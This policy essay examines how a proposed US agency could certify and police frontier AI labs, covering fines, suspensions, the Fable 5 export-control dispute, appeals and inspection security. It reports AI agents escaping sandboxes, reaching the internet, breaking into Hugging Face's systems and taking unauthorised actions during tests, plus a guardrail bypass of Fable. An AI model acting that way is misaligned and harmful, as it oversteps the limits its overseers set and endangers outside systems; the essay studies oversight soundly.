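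The table applies a similar ladder to Larkmoor, the invented lab whose security team ran servers without central logs. The triggers are illustrations.

| Response | Possible trigger | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective plan with a deadline | Inspectors find the unlogged servers | The logs work when inspectors return |
| Fine | The deadline passes and nothing has changed | Larkmoor pays and reconnects the servers |
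| Limit on one activity | Agents on those servers can reach the internet | Inspectors try the route and fail |
| Suspension of a training run or internal deployment | A model keeps escaping its sandbox despite repairs | The containment passes a new test |
| Loss of the certificate | Larkmoor falsifies logs or defies an order | A full new inspection |

The agency should be able to skip enforcement steps. OpenAI's agents had a new route to the internet by July 8, 2026, and were inside Hugging Face's systems on July 11, so a 30-day deadline would have come too late. Inspectors who find an open route need to stop work on the affected machines that day, while the lab writes its repair plan.

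Fines alone would put little pressure on a rich lab. A lab with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so a $5 million daily fine would cost it less than 5 percent of its revenue. Mitch and colleagues also suggest capping total fines at, for example, 2 percent of annual revenue. A lab with $1 billion in annual revenue would reach that cap after a $10 million fine and two days of $5 million fines, and would then have no further financial reason to hurry.

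### What losing the certificate would have to mean

A certificate matters only if a lab can't comfortably do without it. A contractor that finds the rules for classified work too burdensome can give up that work, and an AI lab could likewise give up federal contracts if they were all it stood to lose.

The law could instead make the certificate a licence, without which a lab couldn't start large training runs or give its most capable models new permissions. This would hurt an uncertified lab quickly, because labs recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release, as Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional. A lab that couldn't train a successor would soon be selling an outdated product.

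Products already on sale should normally stay available, unless they are the source of the danger, because the hospitals and banks that rely on them had no part in the lab's failure. The lab would also have to keep guarding its weights and monitoring its agents, since thieves would want the weights whether or not the lab had a certificate.

### Stopping one part of a pipeline

Pausing a training run is technically simple, because labs regularly save intermediate versions of the model and can restart from the latest one. The lab mainly loses time. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, leaving them idle would waste $4.8 million a day, although the lab could give some of them other work.

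The harder problem is that research, testing and defence use the same models and machines. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from producing output in research clusters for jobs that could execute code. It reported that securing those environments came at great cost and delayed its research. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly halted its own, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Labs use those evaluations to learn what a new model can do, so stopping them removes one danger but leaves the lab knowing less about others.

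An order suspending all internal use of a lab's best model could also disable the lab's defences, because that model might be monitoring the others. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

An order should therefore list the jobs that must stop and the work that must continue, such as monitoring, security repairs and tests in an isolated environment. Those exceptions would create a loophole, because research that makes an AI agent follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better product. The agency could approve each exception and cap the computing power used for it, but agency engineers would then have to judge the purpose of individual experiments.

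### Nineteen days without Fable

The recent suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 gives a basis for the fear that officials would use such powers arbitrarily. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the version without Fable's extra guardrails. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

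The two sides disagree about the cause. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's guardrails that could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, known software flaws, which other companies' models could also find. The letter gave no details of the concern, so outsiders had little basis for choosing between the accounts.

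Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs an export licence. It takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Officials had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but this was the first time they had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence users in certain countries, yet covered foreign nationals everywhere. The essay also questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, because the user never receives the weights.

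On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. A secret letter had by then led to commitments from Anthropic. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on future releases.

No court settled whether the order was legal. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a legal software company, had sued to overturn it. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

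S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He added that labs now knew his bureau had tools to use against those that avoided the government's voluntary testing process. This remark puts pressure on labs to take part.

Many observers suspected a political motive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that the order singled out a company that the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. That doesn't prove retaliation, and confusion may explain much of the order, since industry and government had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass of a model's guardrails must be to warrant action. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, a person familiar with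 the dispute said such a measure might have prevented the controls.

OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 in the same weeks, at the government's request. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, argued in Hyperdimensional that nobody, including the administration, knew what a lab had to do to get approval, so officials would keep refusing it.

The government did all this under an existing law, without a certification agency. Refusing to create an agency would therefore not protect labs from arbitrary orders. Creating one might not protect them either, unless Congress also stopped other departments from using export letters to bypass the agency's procedures.

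### Thresholds, deadlines, reasons and appeals

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes rules for federal reviews of new models that would also suit an inspectorate. The government would publish what triggers a review, how long it can last and which outcomes are possible. If the review reached its time limit, the lab could release its model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Every decision would come with written reasons and a right of appeal to another authority.

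An AI agency could publish the conditions for a suspension, such as an open route from a sandbox to the internet, without revealing how its inspectors check for them. Similarly, export rules have long stated publicly how strong encryption must be before controls apply, while the government has kept its methods of assessing that strength classified.

Each of these safeguards has a drawback. A lab can design its work to stay just below a published threshold, and the threshold may be out of date within months. A deadline protects labs from endless delay, but an understaffed agency might have to let a suspension lapse while the danger remains. A lab could make this more likely by supplying evidence slowly, so the countdown should pause whenever the lab is late. Written reasons may leave out the most important evidence if it comes from an intelligence agency.

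Appeals to a court are essential but often slow. Legion filed its lawsuit on 23 June, and a week later the government lifted the controls. One solution is to let the agency stop an activity for 14 days on its own authority and require a judge to approve any extension. The judge would need independent technical advisers, since otherwise the court would have to rely on competing experts from the agency and the lab.

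SAFE-AI would also have a five-member board oversee major enforcement decisions. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them. This would make it harder for one official to punish a lab, but the protection would be much weaker if the president could dismiss members who disagree.

### Would the cost protect the biggest labs?

Big companies can absorb costs that would stop a small rival. Mitch and colleagues report that many firms with fewer than 50 employees see the security rules for defence work as a serious barrier, partly because they have no dedicated security staff. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that stricter controls will also raise the barrier to building frontier models.

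Fixed costs cause most of this problem. A small lab pays less for monitoring, because monitoring costs grow with the number of agents a lab runs. But a lab with one cluster needs secure buildings and security specialists almost as much as a lab with five. If every lab paid the same inspection fee of $21 million, the illustrative figure for six labs, the fee would take 21 percent of a $100 million research budget and 2.1 percent of a $1 billion one.

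A size threshold would exempt most start-ups, and fees based on computing power would help those just above it. But a growing lab might hold its research spending just below the threshold, at $990 million, to avoid inspection. Congress could reduce that incentive by phasing in the duties over two years.

Officials can also favour large companies when they decide who may use restricted models. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations that the government has approved to use them, using unpublished criteria. Smaller firms and researchers have little chance of negotiating a place on such a list. Reuters reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". An agency that certifies pipelines doesn't need the power to choose who uses a model, and the law should withhold it.

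### Six labs' secrets in one place

An agency that inspected six labs would collect their security plans, network scans and penetration test reports. A spy who stole those files would learn which lab was easiest to break into and how to do it.

Something close to this has already happened. In January 2024 hackers broke into the system American chemical plants had used to submit security plans and assessments of their own weaknesses under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran the system, found no evidence that they had taken data but warned the plants that the hackers might have accessed it. The programme had lapsed six months earlier, but the system still held the plants' files.

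The main safeguard is to inspect on the lab's premises and leave the sensitive evidence there. The agency would keep its findings and a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. Without keeping a copy of a log, inspectors could later prove that it was unchanged. The agency should also delete details of a weakness once the lab has fixed it.

This would make inspections slower and comparisons between labs harder. Inspectors would also depend on the lab to preserve the files, because a fingerprint can reveal a change but can't restore a deleted log. The agency could treat a missing file as a failed requirement. None of this would stop inspectors from revealing what they remember, and a foreign intelligence service might find it easier to recruit one of them than to break into a lab.

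### Delay at home, no inspection abroad

An American agency could slow American labs while their foreign rivals carried on. If the nearest rival were six months behind, a three-week suspension would use up about 12 percent of that lead.

A lab with poor security can lose its entire lead in a day if someone copies its model weights. Security inspections are the most likely to annoy a lab, but they would also protect its lead. This argument is weaker for oversight of AI agents, because a rival that lets its agents run unmonitored may move faster, at least until something goes wrong.

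A firm deadline for the agency's decisions would limit delays. The law could also require foreign labs to accept inspection before selling to American customers. This requirement would not cover labs that sell only in other countries or those that publish their weights for anyone to download.

International verification would go further, but the methods that are easiest to set up reveal the least. Krawec rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible because researchers could build it without any government's or lab's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency has one for nuclear activity. Software adds news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts check the entries. An AI version might show that a foreign company had bought 50,000 chips, but not whether the company's AI agents could reach the internet.

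Krawec gives voluntary declarations by labs a medium rating and compulsory hardware inventories a low one. Still, chips are a better basis for an agreement than software, because a treaty inspector can count the chips in a building but not the copies of a model. The R Street Institute, a think tank that criticised the Fable order, argues that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods. But inspectors would learn little from even an accurate chip count about how well a foreign lab supervised its agents.

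### False comfort

A certificate could make a lab's customers, neighbours and managers less careful, even though tests run by competent and honest people can miss serious problems. Anthropic first described its models' break-ins as closer to an operational failure, but later found that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added a test to see what a model does when a hacking exercise has no legitimate solution. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about a model built for long tasks, and wrote that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

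Official testers can also cause the kind of harm they are trying to prevent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident, disclosed by Britain's AI Security Institute on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test. A certifying agency should have to meet its own containment standard when it runs such tests.

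The usual safeguards are a narrow scope, an early expiry date and a public list of exceptions. They make a certificate less misleading but less useful to a customer who wants a simple answer. Congress should also be wary of protecting certified labs from lawsuits, as some proposals for voluntary certificates would, because a protected lab would have less reason to fix a danger that the inspectors had missed. A compulsory scheme doesn't need to offer this protection to persuade labs to take part.

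After a serious incident, the public register should mark the certificate as "under review" the same day. The agency would have a conflict of interest, because finding that the lab had been unsafe all along could mean admitting that its inspectors had been wrong. A separate body should therefore investigate, as happens after American air crashes. It would need some of the same scarce specialists as the agency and the labs.
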